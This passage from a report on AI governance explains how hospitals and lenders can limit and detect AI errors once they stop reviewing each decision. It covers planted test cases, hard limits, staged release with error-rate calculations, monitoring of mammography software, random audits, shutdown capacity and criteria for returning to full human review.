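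A hospital or bank could counter this by adding cases with known errors to the queue, much as airport security systems show screeners images of fake weapons. This would keep reviewers alert and measure *c* directly. Adding cases in which the AI is known to be right would measure *f*. It is unclear how many such cases reviewers need. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, including its omissions. If they were too obvious, reviewers would catch them but still miss real mistakes.

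## Controls that replace review of each decision

A hospital or bank that stops reviewing every AI decision still needs to prevent errors, notice them and limit the harm. Several other controls can partly do this, and the right choice depends on how an unreviewed system is likely to fail.

### How unreviewed systems fail

A hundred doctors who renew prescriptions will make different mistakes on different days, but a program that misses one drug interaction will miss it for every patient who takes those two drugs until someone notices. One correction then protects all later patients, but a lot of harm can happen first. For example, Knight Capital's faulty code made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

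Accuracy can also drift when patients, equipment or markets change, even if the AI itself does not. After a Scottish breast screening service upgraded the software on its X-ray machines, one AI product would have recalled 24–39% of women for tests each month, up from 8–13%, while the human readers' recall rate hardly changed.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a slower drift. They set the threshold for Google's mammography AI using images from 2016, then ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without its output affecting care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked mammograms by suspicion as well as before, so the researchers could partly correct the problem by changing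 the threshold.

Providers' product updates can cause a similar shift. AuntMinnie's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* describes a new version of a program that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. In patients without stents, the new version's mean score was 288.5, compared with 452.7 for the old one. The update moved 18 cases from the moderate category to the minimal one, and the old version did better in most cases.

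The EDPS warns that a system may not recognise and hand over cases that fall outside anything its developers tested, particularly if its designers gave it no mechanism for doing so. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Credit software could likewise return an ordinary-looking score for an applicant whose income records make no sense.

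The staff who used to do the work may also be unable to resume it. They may have lost some skill, although the evidence on that is mixed, or their employer may have cut their jobs. Gaube and colleagues add that a safe handover requires people to understand the situation they are taking over. For example, a radiologist who returns to reading normal mammograms after a year would need to know which recent all-clear results to distrust.

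### Limiting what the system may do

The simplest protection is to limit what the system does. A narrow task produces fewer unusual cases, and testers can cover more of it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara's certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, which restricts how long a wrong renewal can continue.

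A hard limit is a rule that applies whatever the AI outputs, but it only blocks actions that someone foresaw. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that "hard stops" prevent Doctronic's system from dispensing controlled substances. A lender could similarly cap the size of each automated loan and the total it lends in a day. The daily cap matters because many small loans from a faulty system can add up to a lot of damage. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound while it keeps working in a bank's systems.

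Automatic referral sends doubtful cases to a person. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a test of this method by Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 past mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. The AI made the recall decision only when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the remaining exams. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), detection and recall rates stayed close to those of standard practice.

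One of the researchers told RSNA in 2025 that radiologists might eventually not need to see some women's mammograms, but "we're not there yet". Referral works only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and new equipment or an update can make the two diverge.

### Staged release

Staged release limits how many people a new system can harm before anyone knows how well it works. A cautious firm can start with a silent stage, in which nobody acts on the software's output, as Kelly and colleagues did in London. It can then go through stages like Doctronic's, in which people first approve decisions in advance and later check only a sample.

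The number of decisions in each stage limits how low an error rate it can establish. If each decision has the same probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* decisions without a serious error.

If doctors found no serious errors among Doctronic's first 250 patients, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/250, or 1.2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error. If they found one, they would have to review about 47,000 cases in total.

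Under Utah's newer rule of 250 renewals per drug group, finding no serious errors across nine groups would mean that the overall rate of serious errors is probably below 0.13%. But the upper limit on the rate for each group would still be 1.2%, so a fault that affects only blood thinners could easily go unnoticed.

A firm can use the same limit to choose the size of the next stage. If a 1.2% error rate is still plausible, letting the software act alone risks about 12 serious errors for 1,000 patients and 1,200 for 100,000. Twelve errors might be tolerable if each one delays an allergy tablet, but not if each one causes a stroke.

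These calculations assume that future patients will resemble past ones. Even 30,000 clean cases are weak evidence about next year if the hospital replaces its scanners.

### How Vara's monitoring works

Vara built its monitoring system, ATMON, to catch these changes and return the affected site to full reading by radiologists. ATMON tracks each site's X-ray equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, computer system health, and daily performance signals. It also sets each site's operating point, the cut-off that determines which mammograms the software reports as clearly normal.

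Vara (2026) calls ATMON a real-time system, but some of these signals take much longer than others to reveal a problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the company's main study. Its figures work out at about 2,000 women a month per site, and the software labelled 57% of all exams normal.

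At a site of that size, the monthly share of normal labels would typically vary by about one percentage point by chance. A jump from 57% to 62% would therefore stand out within a few weeks. It would not show whether the software had become worse, because the site might have started inviting a different age group.

The number of cancers found is more informative but takes much longer to reveal a problem. A site that screens 2,000 women a month finds about 12 cancers, and chance alone can move that number by three or four. If the site began to miss half its cancers, a month or two of data would probably reveal it. If it began to miss one in ten, a standard statistical test would need almost two years of data for an even chance of detecting the fall. Combining data from 12 such sites would shorten this to about two months, but only if the fault affected all of them.

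Better statistics can help a little. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up small departures from the expected rate and can reveal a steady decline sooner than separate monthly checks. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which proposes formal tests for such changes, acknowledges the more basic problem that a hospital needs the correct answers to measure accuracy, and these often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. In breast screening, a missed cancer may be discovered only when the woman has symptoms or returns for her next mammogram.

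Vara (2025) says it monitors every AI prediction and connects it to clinical outcomes, which is the right approach. In its announcements, however, Vara does not disclose ATMON's limits or how often the system has returned a site to radiologists. Vara also says ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the AI Act will require. ATMON is software, so this can be true only if a person receives its warnings and has the power to act on them.

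### What radiologists find in the "normal" mammograms

PRAIM also gives an estimate of how many cancers a screening programme would miss if radiologists stopped reading the exams that the software labels normal. The software labelled 262,055 exams normal. Radiologists recalled 3,067 of these women and found cancer in 45, or 1.6% of all the cancers that the screening found. If nobody had read these mammograms, those 45 women would have been diagnosed later, and about 3,000 others would have avoided a false alarm.

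Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared the exams it labelled normal without a radiologist reading them, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. That is slightly less than the 17.6% increase when radiologists read every exam. Among women whose radiologists used the AI, its prompts to look again at suspicious exams led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while radiologists found only 20 cancers in exams it had labelled normal.

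The figure of 45 may be too low. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" exams when none of them used the AI viewer, and so none saw the software's label, but 1.3 when at least one could see it. That fits the worry that the label makes radiologists less careful, although the numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the AI. If the higher rate had applied to all the "normal" exams, radiologists would have found about 61 cancers. Neither 45 nor 61 includes cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study.

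Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each exam labelled normal. At that pace, reading all 262,055 exams twice would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly 126 hours for each of the 45 cancers. Radiologists are scarce and might find more cancers if they spent those hours on suspicious exams, although many patients would consider 126 hours per cancer worthwhile.

### What a random audit can find

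In an audit, people examine a sample of the decisions that the system made alone. This can reveal mistakes the system made with high confidence and never referred to a person. Suppose a lender or clinic makes 10,000 automated decisions a month, 10 of which contain a serious error, and a reviewer needs three minutes per case and recognises every error.

| Share reviewed | Reviewers' time | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
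|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 hours | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 50 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 26% | 130 hours | 2.6 | 5% |
| 100% | 500 hours | 10 | 0% |

A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any given error, so if there are ten errors, it has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of missing them all. The final phase of Doctronic's agreement allows monthly samples as small as 5%, which would miss all ten more often than not.

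If the errors continue at the same rate, repeated audits will probably reveal them. Three monthly samples of 10% have only about a 4% chance of missing every error. By the third audit, however, the system will have made 30 serious errors. Audits are therefore much better at finding a persistent fault than at catching individual mistakes.

A firm can improve these odds by reviewing more of the decisions where it expects errors. Suppose all ten errors involve blood thinners, which account for 500 of the 10,000 decisions. Reviewing all 500 takes 25 hours and finds every error. The other 25 hours can go to a random sample of the remaining decisions, because nobody can predict every fault.

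Kundu (2025) tested AI models on two collections of mammograms and found that they did notably worse for some subgroups. The study recommends monitoring those subgroups over time. An average across all women could hide such a problem.

Auditors should judge each case before they see the AI's answer, since people tend to defer to it. A firm can also keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and test every software update on them before release. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* recommends this as a quick alternative to a new clinical trial. The test would detect a bad update, but not a change in the patients or the X-ray machines.

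### Tracking what happened afterwards

An auditor working from a chatbot's notes cannot see a symptom that the patient never mentioned. Outcome tracking can reveal errors that result, because it follows what happens to people after the decision. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. A stronger rule would have someone check hospital records for patients with recent automated renewals.

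A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can fill part of this gap by approving a small random selection of applicants just below its cut-off and seeing how many default. It would lose some money on these loans but learn whether the cut-off was wrong. Without such a test, a model that is too harsh on certain applicants may look accurate for years.

### Shutting the system down

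Stopping a faulty system helps only if someone can do its work. In the example above, reviewing all 10,000 decisions takes 500 hours a month, the work of more than three full-time employees. A 10% audit takes 50 hours. If the firm employs only enough people for the audit, a shutdown leaves it 450 hours short each month, so patients or borrowers wait longer for decisions.

If radiologists at a single site like those in PRAIM had to fully read the mammograms that the software had been clearing, they would need about 25 extra hours a month, which colleagues could probably absorb. But a bad software update could affect every site at once. If all of Vara's customers, who do 250,000 screenings a month, used autonomous triage and then had to stop, radiologists would need about 3,000 extra hours a month.

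Doctronic may be better placed to handle a shutdown. In its proposal, the company says that more than 100 doctors in Utah already see patients by video for $39 a visit, but it does not promise that they would be free to take over the renewals.

A firm should also rehearse a shutdown. It could turn the software off for a day every few months and have staff do the work. That would show whether the switch works and how quickly a backlog grows, and give staff practice. Utah's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but does not require a rehearsal.

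### People the system has already harmed

Auditing a sample of decisions does little for a person the system has already harmed. A 10% audit leaves 90% of wrong decisions unexamined, and it usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. Finding an error in one patient's prescription may protect the next patient, but it can't reverse the kidney damage the first patient has already suffered.

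Being able to appeal to a person helps a borrower who knows they were refused because of a debt they had repaid, but not a woman who does not know that her mammogram was wrongly read as clear. Firms therefore also need to review past cases whenever they find a fault. If an audit shows that a credit model misread payslips from one employer, the lender should find the refused applicants who submitted those payslips, review their cases and contact them. A screening programme could re-read the mammograms from a faulty machine and invite some women back.

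This requires records of what information the system had and which version of the software made the decision. Doctronic's promised log should make such a search possible. Someone still has to carry it out, and a firm has a reason not to look for people it may have to compensate.

### When to return to full review

A firm should decide in advance what evidence would make it restore case-by-case review. Once it has saved the money, it will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Reasonable triggers include:

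- *A grave error that could happen again.* If the error could kill someone, one case is enough.
- *Too many errors in an audit.* The firm sets the number before it sees the results.
- *An unexplained change in a monitored rate.* Examples are a sudden rise in automated approvals or in successful appeals. The firm should not wait for proof that anyone came to harm.
- *A significant change to the software or equipment.* Review resumes until the system has passed new tests.
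- *A failure of the monitoring itself.* If audits fall behind or outcome data stop arriving, nobody knows whether the system is still safe.

The number of audit errors that triggers a return to full review is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose a lender tolerates serious errors in 0.1% of decisions and audits 1,000 cases a month, so that it expects one error per audit at the tolerated rate. If it restores full review after three errors, it will do so unnecessarily in about 8% of months, and it will have a 58% chance each month of detecting a tripled error rate. If it waits for four errors, false alarms fall to 2% of months, but the chance of detection falls to 35%. A lender making small loans might choose four, while a clinic renewing heart drugs should probably choose a lower number and accept more false alarms.

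The return can be limited to one site or one group of drugs if the firm knows the cause. If it doesn't, it should assume that the fault affects every case. After a repair, the count of clean cases should start again from zero, because the earlier cases tested a different version of the system.
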